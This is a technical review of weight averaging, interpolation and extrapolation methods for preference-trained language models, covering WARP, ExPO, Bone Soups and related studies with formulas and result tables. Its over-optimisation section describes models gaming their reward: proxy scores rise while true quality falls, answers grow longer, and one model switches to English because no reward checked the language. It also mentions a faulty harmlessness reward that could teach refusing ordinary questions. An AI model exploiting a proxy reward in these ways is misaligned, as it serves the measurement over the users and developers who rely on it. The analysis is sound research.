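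The benefit of merging depends on using separate runs. Ramé and colleagues also averaged four checkpoints from one run, taken after 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 steps, and found no improvement. The variance formula predicts little benefit because checkpoints from the same run share most of their errors. If those errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging four checkpoints would remove only 7.5% of the expected loss.

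Runs with the same reward changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions, while in supervised fine-tuning the angles are typically 40° to 80°. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because models in reinforcement learning train on their own answers, whereas supervised models all imitate the same ones. A small component shared by the runs could still account for much of the reward if most of the other changes to the weights hardly affected the reward. Averaging would then keep the shared component and shrink the rest, which fits the lower KL divergence.

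The angle between the weight changes also differs from the correlation ρ in the variance formula, which describes errors measured from the peak. Two runs can change the weights in perpendicular directions and still share most of their error if both stop far short of the peak.

Spherical merging and extrapolating the ordinary average both lengthen the average change. They performed similarly at low KL divergence, but spherical merging did better at high divergence. At λ = 0.5, the methods differ only in how far they scale the average change. Spherical merging scales each layer by its own factor (1.41 if the two models' changes to that layer are 90° apart, but only 1.15 if they are 60° apart), whereas extrapolation uses one factor for the whole network. Some of spherical merging's benefit may therefore come from scaling the layers differently.

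### Interpolating back towards the starting model

Averaging runs reduces the errors that differ between them. Interpolating back towards the starting model recovers abilities that training has damaged, usually with some loss of reward. Let s be the fraction of the merged change to keep, so that s = 0 gives the starting model and s = 1 gives the merged model.

Ramé and colleagues found that reducing s lowered the KL divergence proportionally more than it lowered the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* gives a local approximation in which KL divergence grows with the square of the change in weights, so keeping 30% of the change should keep 9% of the divergence. But the measured divergence was nearly proportional to s, so the approximation doesn't hold well over the whole distance. The divergence fell proportionally more than the reward mainly because the reward rose quickly near the starting model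 and more slowly further away.

Someone who cares only about the measured reward would choose s = 1 here. Moving back toward the starting model is useful to people who also want to keep its abilities, or who distrust the reward model on answers unlike those it was trained on. When Ramé and colleagues interpolated a single run back, the gain was much smaller than for a merged pair.

Moving back toward the original weights doesn't reliably preserve abilities in other settings. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained a small reward model on human or AI preference labels, then trained a larger model on the small model's judgements. They kept a fraction s of the larger model's change in weights and measured its accuracy on the dataset it had trained on and on two others. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate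 the larger model was than the small one.

| Larger model and training dataset | s | Training dataset | First other dataset | Second other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 1 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| | 0.75 | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| | 0.5 | −17.20 | 3.73 | −10.01 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 1 | −3.06 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| | 0.75 | −6.23 | −4.00 | −0.12 |
| | 0.5 | −21.20 | −4.51 | −8.51 |
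| Llama, RAIL | 1 | 1.03 | 2.44 | 2.04 |
| | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.94 | 0.80 |
| | 0.5 | −4.22 | −2.48 | −1.89 |

For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset about helpfulness, keeping 75% of the change improved accuracy on both other datasets and lowered it by only 0.33 points on HelpSteer3. In the other two settings, it reduced accuracy on all three datasets. Even for Llama trained on HelpSteer3, stopping training early did better on two of the three datasets. It improved accuracy on all three, by 2.47, 3.80 and 6.26 points.

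The starting point probably explains the large losses at s = 0.5. WARP starts from a model that can already hold a conversation, so interpolating back towards it still gives a working assistant. The larger models that Le and colleagues used had never been trained to score answers, so interpolating back towards them may undo the training. When they kept only 25% of the change in Llama's weights from training on HelpSteer3, its accuracy on that dataset fell to 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers.

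### Repeating the procedure

Ramé and colleagues ran WARP for five rounds with two models per round, starting each new round from the previous merged model with s = 0.3. Each round improved the reward and its trade-off with KL divergence, with smaller gains in later rounds. Starting the second round from s = 0.5 gave better results at high divergence, but s = 0.3 was better below 65.

They also compared the models' answers with those of three open models from Mistral. An answer earned 0.5 points if it was judged slightly better, 1 if better and 1.5 if much better, and lost the same amounts if it was judged worse.

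| Model | Total training steps | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run with a moving anchor | 9,000 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 18,000 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 46,000 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 66,000 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first round of merging improved the scores by 0.05 to 0.07, the next two rounds added 0.03 to 0.05, and the last two added nothing. These comparisons suggest that the gains extend beyond the reward model's scores, but they don't include one continuous run of 18,000 steps, so the extra training may account for part of the improvement.

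The model from the third round also scored 66.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 1.1. That difference is weak evidence about merging, because Google had trained Gemma 1.1 with the method described in *BOND*.

Merging can't remove mistakes in the reward model, since every run trains on the same scores. The reward model tended to favour long answers, and the third-round model wrote longer answers than the first-round model at the same KL divergence. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in the reward model itself, by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights before training the language model.

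In another experiment with answer length, Ramé and colleagues trained one model with an added penalty of 0.0005 times the length of each answer, then merged it with a model trained without the penalty. The merged model wrote shorter answers and had a better trade-off between the original reward and KL divergence. They suggest that merging worked better because training on different rewards made the two models more varied. In the variance formula, this corresponds to a lower correlation between the runs' errors. A second reward could therefore improve a merged model's score on the first reward even if the second contained no useful information about the first, although merging also helped when both runs used the same reward.

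## Extrapolating past a trained model from its starting point

Averaging can't remove a shortfall that all the runs share, but going further in the direction that training took might. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, proposed doing this without any more training. They first posted the paper in April 2024 and published a revised version in 2025. Their method, ExPO, computes

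θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting model, θ₁ is the model trained from it and α is a positive number. This is the formula for combining two models with λ = 1 + α, and it is also the second extrapolation that Bone Soups applies to its merged models. The only cost is the search for a good α, which requires generating and scoring answers but no gradient steps.

### The first-order argument

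Let ω(θ) be how well the answers of a model with weights θ match people's preferences. Nobody has a formula for ω, so Zheng and colleagues estimate it with a reward model. Write Δ for the change θ₁ − θ₀. If Δ is small, ω should change along it almost in a straight line:

ω(θ₀ + γΔ) ≈ ω(θ₀) + γ · ∇ω(θ₀) · Δ,

where ∇ω(θ₀) holds the slope of ω with respect to each weight at the starting model. At γ = 1 the left side is ω(θ₁), so the slope term is roughly ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀), which is positive if training helped. Setting γ = 1 + α then gives

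ω(θ₂) ≈ ω(θ₁) + α[ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀)].

If training raised the score by 2 points, extrapolating with α = 0.5 should add about one more.

Zheng and colleagues offer two observations in support. First, preference training changes the weights very little. In zephyr-7b-dpo, an open chat model, direct preference optimisation moved the weights a total distance of 0.036, compared with 0.988 for the supervised fine-tuning before it. Second, the scores of models interpolated between θ₀ and θ₁ rose steadily from θ₀'s score to θ₁'s.

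Neither observation shows that the score keeps rising beyond θ₁, since a score that peaked exactly at θ₁ would also rise all the way from θ₀ to θ₁. The straight-line formula has no peak, so under it the best α would be infinite. The effect of a small step past θ₁ depends on the slope at θ₁, which is zero at a maximum. ExPO therefore also relies on the assumption that training stopped before the score's maximum along this line.

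### How far past the trained model to go

A case with one weight shows how the useful values of α depend on where training stopped. Put the starting model at 0 and the peak of the reward at 1, and let the reward fall short of its peak by (1 − θ)². Training covers a fraction s of the distance, so the trained model is at s and the extrapolated model is at (1 + α)s. Its shortfall is

(1 − (1 + α)s)².

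This is zero at α = 1/s − 1. At larger α the model overshoots the peak, and it stops outperforming the trained model once it is as far past the peak as the trained model is short of it. That happens when (1 + α)s − 1 = 1 − s, or α = 2(1/s − 1).

| Fraction s covered by training | Best α | α at which the benefit is gone | Share of the possible gain still missing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 18 | 81% |
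| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25% |

At s = 0.8, any α above 0.5 gives a worse model than no extrapolation. At s = 0.95, extrapolation can gain almost nothing, and α = 0.2 makes the shortfall nearly eight times as large.

With more than one weight, training can also go wrong sideways. Suppose that the reward has the same curvature in every direction, that the distance from the starting model to the peak is 1, and that the trained model has covered a fraction s of it while also drifting at right angles by a distance whose square is q. Extrapolation multiplies the drift along with the progress, so the shortfall becomes

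(1 − (1 + α)s)² + (1 + α)²q.

This is smallest when 1 + α = s/(s² + q), so a positive α helps only if q is below s(1 − s), which is 0.16 at s = 0.8. A run with a larger q would score higher after a step back towards the starting model. Averaging two runs with independent drift halves q, so the best α is larger after averaging.

### Extrapolating partly trained models

Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on new, shorter versions of the zephyr-7b-dpo run, stopped after 10%, 20% and 40% of its 478 steps. The full run makes one pass over about 61,000 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4. For each model, they chose the α that gave the highest-scoring answers to 1,000 held-out prompts, according to a separate reward model.

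They then tested the chosen models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and the win rate is the average probability that it picks the tested model's answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. The starting model had a reward of 3.42 and a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%.

| Share of training steps | Chosen α | Reward before | Reward after | Length-controlled win rate before | Length-controlled win rate after |
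|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 3.97 | 6.57 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.70 | 6.95 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.77 | 6.75 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Extrapolation raised the win rate of the model trained on a fifth of the data from 12.9% to 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for the full run without extrapolation. Training the smaller run and searching for α took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, instead of 12 hours for the full run. Extrapolation also raised the fully trained model's win rate to 20.2%. The 1.1-point difference between the two extrapolated models means little, since a win rate near 20% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

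In the one-weight example, the best α shows how far training got, because s = 1/(1 + α). The four chosen values of α would put the runs at 11%, 29%, 67% and 77% of the way to the peak. If the runs lay on one line, extrapolation would take all four to the same place. It does bring their rewards much closer together, reducing the spread from 2.19 to 0.43.

The straight-line formula was less accurate. It predicted gains of 4.4, 3.2, 1.2 and 0.8 points of reward for the four models, but the actual gains were 2.60, 2.25, 0.98 and 0.36.

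In the search for α, reward also fell much faster past its peak than it would if it were quadratic in α. For the 40% run, reward was highest at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.6 it was already lower than without extrapolation. If reward were quadratic, extrapolation would have helped up to α = 1. When α is far too large, the models write gibberish or fail to end their answers. The best α may therefore be where the model starts to break, not the peak of a smooth curve, in which case the estimates of s are too high or too low by an unknown amount.

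### Twelve open models

Zheng and colleagues next extrapolated twelve open models that other groups had trained. The models had between 1.8 billion and 70 billion weights, and their developers had trained them with one or more rounds of direct preference optimisation or with reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues tried α from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and again used the separate reward model to choose the value.

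All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by between 0.3 points (internlm2-1.8b) and 4.5 points (tulu2-70b), and the MT-Bench score rose by up to 0.37 on a scale of 1 to 10. Several of these gains are small enough to be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all twelve models improving. If each model independently had an even chance of improving, all twelve would improve only once in 4,096 tries, although models from the same family aren't fully independent. Zheng and colleagues also avoided one bias in favour of merged models by choosing α on one set of prompts and measuring win rates on another, with a different judge.

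For seven of the twelve models, the chosen α was 0.5, the largest value tried. Larger values might have improved these models' scores further or broken them.

### Whether the models were undertrained

Zheng and colleagues infer from these gains that existing models may not have been "trained to optimality". This is right in one sense, because other settings of the same weights scored higher than the released ones with both the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo.

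Extrapolation can raise a model's AlpacaEval score even if training fully maximised its own objective. The developers trained on their own preference data or reward models, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. AlpacaEval measures GPT-4 Turbo's preferences and has no such penalty. Extrapolating with α = 0.3 is roughly equivalent to dividing the penalty coefficient β by 1.3, so even a perfectly trained model would score higher if its developers had set a stronger penalty than is best for AlpacaEval. Measuring the training objective, including the penalty, before and after extrapolation would distinguish this explanation from undertraining.

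Answer length accounts for part of the gains. The win rate of internlm2-20b rose by 10.1 points raw, but by only 2.4 points with length control. Across the twelve models, the average gain was 4.4 points raw and 2.1 with length control. On the 1,000 held-out prompts, answers from the 20% run grew from 294 to 567 tokens.

But length can't be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues also trained models on the same preference data in a different order, starting with the pairs in which the preferred answer was longest relative to the other one. After 10% of the steps, this model wrote answers of 770 tokens and had a reward of 4.62. The extrapolated model from the ordinary 10% run had a higher reward, 5.82, with shorter answers of 541 tokens. The length-biased models gained almost nothing from extrapolation, and at 40% of the steps no value of α helped. Extrapolation amplifies whatever a run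 has learned, and these runs had mostly learned to write long answers.

If undertraining were the only cause, longer or faster training should reach the same peak without extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues tested this by varying the 20% run.

| Change to the 20% run | Reward before | Chosen α | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.37 | 2.5 | 6.08 |
| Two passes over the data | 4.93 | 0.3 | 5.06 |
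| Three passes over the data | 4.47 | none helped | – |
| Learning rate doubled | 5.20 | 0.5 | 5.54 |
| Learning rate quadrupled | 5.33 | 0.4 | 5.52 |
| AdaGrad as optimiser | 3.42 | 15.0 | 6.25 |
| RMSprop as optimiser | 4.88 | 0.4 | 5.08 |

(An optimiser is the rule that turns slopes into changes of the weights. The unchanged run used AdamW. Zheng and colleagues measured these rewards on the prompts they used to choose α, so gains of about 0.1 may be chance.)

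More training did shrink the gain from extrapolation, as we would expect if the short run was undertrained. But none of the longer or faster runs, with or without extrapolation, matched the reward of 6.08 that the short run reached with extrapolation, and a third pass over the data lowered the reward. Zheng and colleagues think the longer runs picked up more of the length bias in the data, which turned them away from the best direction. The results with different optimisers also show that a specialist's own reward is a poor guide to the best weights on its line, since the AdaGrad run had the lowest reward before extrapolation and the highest after it.

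A trained model may thus fall short of the highest reward model score because it stopped too early or because it moved in a slightly wrong direction. Extrapolation can fix only the first problem. The fully trained model seems to have had both, because extrapolation raised its reward, but only to 6.52, compared with 6.95 for the extrapolated 20% run.

The result also holds for preference-learning methods other than direct preference optimisation. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated fourteen models that another group had carefully tuned from two starting models with seven such methods. Thirteen gained between 0.02 and 0.71 points of reward, again measured on the prompts used to choose α.

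### Pairs of models that can't be extrapolated

For some pairs of models, extrapolation gave bad results at any α. When Zheng and colleagues used a pre-trained model as θ₀ and its supervised fine-tuned version as θ₁, extrapolation usually brought no improvement and sometimes broke the model, which then had trouble ending its answers. They suspect that supervised fine-tuning adds new knowledge, such as the format of a chat, and moves the weights too far for a linear approximation to hold. The distances in zephyr-7b-dpo fit this explanation. Extrapolating past the supervised model with α = 0.1 would move the weights nearly three times as far as preference training later did.

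Storm-7B, which its developers trained with three rounds of direct preference optimisation, collapsed at α = 0.1. Zheng and colleagues think it had already overfitted to the reward model used in those rounds. In the one-weight picture, such a model is already at or past the peak, so extrapolation makes it sharply worse.

Two models that began from different random weights are even less suited to extrapolation. The difference between their weights isn't a change that training made to either model, and much of it can come from the two networks arranging the same computation differently, as with the Pythia models. Even if one model is much better, there is no reason to expect that moving further away from the other would help.

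The two backbones in Bone Soups were both fine-tuned from θ₀, rather than one from the other. Their weights are θ₀ + δ₁ and θ₀ + δ₂, so the difference between them is δ₁ − δ₂. Changes common to the two short fine-tuning runs cancel, leaving the effect of the different reward weightings and the noise of both runs.

Sharing a starting model makes the direction of extrapolation meaningful, but the step can still be large. With b = 0.6, the extrapolated model for a user who cares about one reward has moved by 3δ₁ − 2δ₂ from the starting model. If the two changes are equally long and 30° apart, this is 1.6 times the length of either. If they are at right angles, as Ramé and colleagues found for reinforcement learning runs on Gemma, it is 3.6 times as long. Extrapolation took the 10% run in ExPO nine times as far from the starting model as training had, so a factor like that needn't be harmful.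 The total distance matters more than the multiplier, and a fully trained backbone has less room to extrapolate than a run that had barely begun.

### Over-optimising the reward

Extrapolating past the trained model can raise the measured reward while making the answers worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

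*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured where this regime begins. Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the study used a reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. The researchers trained proxy reward models, which were imperfect copies of the gold model, on its labels for pairs of answers, and then optimised language models against these proxies. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both methods led to over-optimisation.

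For reinforcement learning, the gold reward gained at a distance d from the starting model follows

R(d) = d(a − c log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and c are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The slope of R is a − c − c log d, so the gold reward peaks at d* = exp(a/c − 1). Writing x for d/d*, the gain relative to its peak is x(1 − log x).

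| Distance relative to the peak, x | Share of the peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |

Extrapolation moves a model along this curve. If KL divergence grows with the square of the change in weights, extrapolating by α multiplies the distance d by 1 + α. A model at half the peak distance would then gain from any α up to 1 and from some larger values, while one already at the peak would lose 11% of its gold reward at α = 0.5 and all of it at α = 1.7. In the *WARP* experiments, KL divergence grew more slowly than the square, so the loss would still occur, but at a larger α. The proxy reward can't be relied on to reveal this loss, because it can keep rising after the gold reward peaks.

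The same pattern appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward for direct preference optimisation and related methods. The formula above fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to the starting model, exaggerated simple features such as length the most.

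The ExPO results show a mild mismatch between reward and preference. After extrapolation, the 10% and 40% runs had rewards of 6.57 and 6.75, higher than the fully trained model's 6.16, but their length-controlled win rates were 16.3% and 16.6%, lower than its 17.3%. A developer choosing by reward alone would have preferred all three extrapolated short runs to the fully trained model, but only one of them had a higher length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

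Extrapolation also enlarges training effects that no reward measured. Zheng and colleagues found that preference training lowered accuracy on GSM8K and that extrapolating the partly trained models lowered it further. Training also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and extrapolation raised it further. These side effects were usually smaller for the twelve released models.

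*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Indian company Gnani.AI, describes a larger side effect of reinforcement learning. The company trained a model for English and eight Indian languages on four kinds of tasks with checkable answers. The model improved at mathematics, science and following instructions, but none of the rewards required it to answer in the language of the request. On questions that asked for a passage from an Indian-language text, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The model could apparently still read the texts, since accuracy roughly doubled among the few answers in the right script, although those may have come from easier questions.

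If the log-odds of answering in English change in proportion to the weights, extrapolating with α = 0.3 would raise the share of English answers from 91.7% to 98%. Going halfway back to the starting model would lower it to 51%, but would also lose some of the gain in mathematics. Changing α can't separate the gain in mathematics from the increase in English answers, because the same change in weights produced both.

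Raj and colleagues fixed the problem in an experimental model by adding a reward for answering in the right language. In another experiment, they trained against a judge (a model that grades answers to tasks without a checkable solution), and the trained model lost some of its other abilities. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, restored 81% of what was lost and kept most of the gains. Both remedies gave the model information that the original reward lacked. Extrapolation can't add such information because it uses only the two existing sets of weights.

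### Extrapolating along reinforcement learning runs

When a program can check answers to mathematics or coding problems, the reward is close to what developers want, so over-optimising a flawed reward model is less of a risk. Wang and colleagues found that the weights in such runs followed nearly straight paths in all 13 settings they tested, which covered three training algorithms and models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. A straight line accounted for about 0.8 of the variation in a typical weight during reinforcement learning, but only about 0.4 during supervised fine-tuning of the same base model.

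Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise. The reward marks a whole solution as right or wrong, so good steps in a failed solution count as bad and mistakes in a successful one count as good. Over many samples these errors cancel, leaving the effect of the most frequent successful patterns, which hardly changes direction. To test the idea, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning. The median share of variation that a straight line explained rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, but fell again when they added too much noise.

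A straight path through the weights gives a developer the direction to extrapolate in, but not the best distance. Wang and colleagues extrapolated along the line through the weights at steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose until about step 900 (α = 2) and then declined. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated direction, which grow with the distance.

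To limit these errors, they alternated blocks of real training with blocks of extrapolation. The table gives the average score on two years of AIME problems, MATH500 (another mathematics set) and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

| Real training steps | Ordinary training | Training alternated with extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.421 | 0.438 |
| 400 | 0.435 | 0.456 |
| 800 | 0.448 | 0.466 |
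| 1,200 | 0.459 | 0.468 |

The alternating runs scored higher than ordinary training for the same number of real steps, but they had taken more steps in total once extrapolated ones are counted. One schedule, which followed every 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones, passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps and roughly 1,000 in total. Ordinary training needed 1,100. Another schedule, which alternated equal blocks of 100, reached 40% after 900 real steps and at least 1,700 in total, whereas ordinary training needed about 1,440. Measured by total steps, extrapolation therefore matched ordinary training or fell slightly behind it. The results are evidence that extrapolation saves much of the compute, but not that it finds weights training couldn't reach.

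Extrapolating the outputs did beat ordinary training. Wang and colleagues combined the logits of two checkpoints, which raised accuracy from 41.9% to 44.6% on AIME 2024, from 31.4% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 and from 88.0% to 89.0% on MATH500. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the first two gains amount to less than one problem each. The ordinarily trained model in this comparison was better at mathematics than the one in the table. It averaged 53.8% on the three sets, higher than the 53.2% that the alternating run reached after 1,200 real steps.

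Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to avoiding the instability that sets in late in training. If they're right, the gain is evidence that the final checkpoint wasn't optimal for its reward. A more stable run might have reached the same accuracy without extrapolation, which requires running two models for every answer.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* extrapolates further, fitting a single direction to each weight matrix over the first 50 training steps and following it to step 1,000. Performance kept improving over that range. Adding more directions or fitting curves didn't improve the extrapolation. The run's direction was therefore set within the first 50 steps, and the model at step 50 was far from the best weights along it. But a model trained for only 50 steps is much easier to beat than a specialist at the end of a full run.

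Extrapolation can also improve one measure without making a model better at its task. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) combined the weights of two coding models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiers (programs that check answers) of different strictness. Moving from one model to the other reduced the number of programs that ran out of time or memory but increased the number that gave wrong results. Extrapolating beyond the second model continued both trends, and resource failures fell below those of either trained model. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to λ = 1.5, and the models collapsed further out. The stable range was narrower for a model with 7 billion weights.

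## What this means for training one model per objective

Xie and colleagues argue that developers who plan to merge models should train them on mixtures of rewards instead of training one specialist per objective. Their case rests on three claims:

1. A specialist may not be the best model for its own reward.
2. Models trained on mixtures make better merged models than specialists do.
3. Both approaches need one training run per objective.

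If all three claims were true, mixtures would give better models for the same compute. There is good evidence that other models beat specialists on the specialists' own rewards, but it doesn't favour mixtures over other remedies. The claims about merging and compute hold only with qualifications.

### Mixed-reward runs also fall short

Averaging the weights of two models trained on the same reward can produce a model that beats both, as in *WARP*, and ExPO can produce a model that beats the one it extrapolates from. Neither method needs a second reward, so the fact that a model trained on one reward can be beaten isn't evidence that its developers should have mixed in another objective.

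Models trained on mixtures of rewards can be beaten in the same way. Xie and colleagues trained separate question-answering models on weighted sums of factuality, relevance and completeness to compare with their merged models. Bone Soups' front dominated the front of the separately trained models. A dominated model also has a lower weighted sum, so these models weren't optimal for the mixtures they were trained on. In these experiments, training seems to fall short of the optimum for mixtures as well as for single rewards.

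### Bone Soups' scores over the whole front

Xie and colleagues compared Bone Soups with rewarded soups and with two methods that don't merge weights. MOD runs all the specialists at once and combines their predictions for each token. RiC uses supervised fine-tuning to train one model to follow reward levels written in the prompt. The table shows hypervolumes, where larger is better.

| Rewards | Rewarded soups | MOD | RiC | Bone Soups |
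|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Summaries: faithfulness and general preference | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | – | – | 0.35 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | – | – | 0.20 |

Bone Soups beat rewarded soups in every row, by 5% to 84%. RiC did better on summaries, but only six of its settings were on the front, compared with all eleven for Bone Soups.

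Xie and colleagues also measured how reliably the preference weights control the rewards. For each of the 55 pairs of their eleven preference settings, they checked whether both rewards changed in the same direction as their weights. On the first three tasks, Bone Soups got every pair right and RiC got 80–85% right. On factuality and completeness, however, Bone Soups got 93% right and rewarded soups got 98%.

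Rewarded soups ranked last of twelve methods for all three pairs of question-answering rewards, but the eight random sets of mixtures that beat them were drawn from a narrow range. Each mixture gave its main reward a weight of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 and split the rest equally between the other two. The ranking therefore shows that the exact weights matter little within this range, but it isn't evidence about very different mixtures.

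The advantage of Bone Soups more likely comes from better models at the ends of the front, or from its second extrapolation away from the starting model, than from specialists' weights merging badly in other methods. MOD combines the specialists' predictions, so it avoids any damage from averaging their weights, yet its hypervolumes are within 0.03 of those of rewarded soups. If bad merging were the main problem, MOD should have done much better.

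All of these scores come from automatic judges, some of them weak. The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness were built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and had accuracies of 73% and 74% on their own test sets. The humour reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish jokes from other text. The language models were also small, with at most 7 billion weights, and wrote at most 200 tokens per answer. The results may not carry over to current models that write long answers.

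### What the merging coefficients contribute

Bone Soups' gain depends heavily on its rule for choosing merging coefficients. When Xie and colleagues kept the backbones but used the preference weights directly as coefficients, much of the gain disappeared.

The paper's main text and appendix describe this result differently. According to the main text, the merged models still did slightly better than rewarded soups for two of the three pairs of rewards. The appendix says they underperformed rewarded soups and mentions no exceptions. Under either description, backbones don't clearly merge better than specialists when both are merged the same way.

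The test is somewhat unfair to the backbones. At b = 0.6, a user who cares only about factuality gets a model whose training reward was 60% factuality, and a user who cares only about relevance gets one whose reward was 40% factuality. The other models lie between these two, so the front is short, and its hypervolume can be small even if every model on it is excellent. Bone Soups normally stretches the front by extrapolating.

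Developers can extrapolate specialists too. Coefficients of 1.2 for a factuality specialist and −0.2 for a relevance specialist would move the factuality model further away from the relevance model, without further training. Xie and colleagues compared extrapolated backbones with interpolated specialists, so their results support Bone Soups as a complete method but don't establish that models trained on mixed rewards are better to merge than specialists.

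### The cost of each approach

With n rewards, both approaches train n final models. Bone Soups' search for b adds the equivalent of 0.6n runs, so three rewards take 4.8 runs instead of 3. A developer could skip the search with little loss of quality, because a fixed b of 0.7 had an average rank of 4.00 in the comparison of twelve methods, against 3.67 for the value the search chose. Without the search, the claim that the two approaches require equal training is fair.

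Both approaches take far less compute than a separate run for every preference. With preference weights in steps of 0.1, separate training takes 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. A coarser grid may not be good enough, since Rame and colleagues warn that small changes in preferences can require a very different model.

The amount of training required differs more when the objectives change. Suppose a developer has two backbones at b = 0.6, trained on mixtures of 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6, and wants to add a third reward. Bone Soups' formula then gives each backbone a weight of 0.6 on its main reward and 0.2 on each of the others, so the developer has to retrain both old backbones and train a third. With specialists, the developer only has to train one new model.

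The developer could avoid the retraining by dropping the formula and following only the three rules behind it. They could keep the old backbones, which give the new reward no weight, and train a third on (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Each mixture would still sum to one and have a dominant weight of 0.6, and the matrix would still be invertible. A user who cared only about the new reward would get coefficients of −1/3, −1/3 and 5/3. Xie and colleagues didn't test mixtures of this kind, but the success of their other eight suggests that the exact formula isn't essential.

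### What separate runs make easier

A specialist can start training once its own reward model is ready. Different teams can train different specialists, as long as they start from the same model, and each team can choose its own prompts, learning rate and stopping point. Backbones can also train in parallel, but none can start until all the reward models are ready.

Separate training also limits the damage from a bad reward. If the harmlessness reward model mistakenly rewards refusing to answer ordinary questions, only the harmlessness specialist learns from it, so the developer can leave that specialist out of the merge and train a replacement. In Bone Soups, every backbone learns from the faulty scores.

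For the same reason, a specialist's behaviour is easier to trace. If its answers get longer as its merging coefficient rises, its reward is the first thing to check, whereas longer answers from a backbone could come from any of the rewards or an interaction between them. Rame and colleagues similarly argue that choosing the trade-off after training is more transparent because people can see the options, while fixing it beforehand leaves the decision to engineers. Bone Soups keeps most of that benefit because users still choose their preference weights after training.

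### Rewards that conflict or differ in difficulty

When two rewards are strongly opposed, specialists trained on them may end up so far apart in weight space that interpolation fails. Backbones stay closer together, but the two rewards partly cancel in every mixture.

In the extreme case where r₂ = −r₁, a backbone at b = 0.6 trains on

0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ = 0.2r₁.

With an unchanged KL coefficient, this is equivalent to training on r₁ with a KL penalty five times as strong. If the weight changes are proportional to the reward, the two backbones move by 0.2δ and −0.2δ, where δ is the change in the specialist's weights. Merging them with coefficients of 3 and −2 then gives 3 × 0.2δ + 2 × 0.2δ = δ, which matches the specialist. But if the runs have independent errors of equal size, the merged model's error is 3.6 times that of one run. Mixtures are therefore a poor choice when rewards are almost exactly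 opposed. Bone Soups' gain on helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict, suggests that mixtures can still work when rewards are only partly opposed.

Rewards that differ in difficulty cause another problem. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, and their correctness fell at first. Cutting the weight on length to a half barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Answers exceeded it clearly more often only when the weight was cut to a quarter.

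Bone Soups relies on reward weights to make its backbones differ. If a model responds to an easy reward in almost the same way at a weight of 0.4 as at 0.6, the difference between the backbones will be mostly noise, and extrapolation will amplify that noise.

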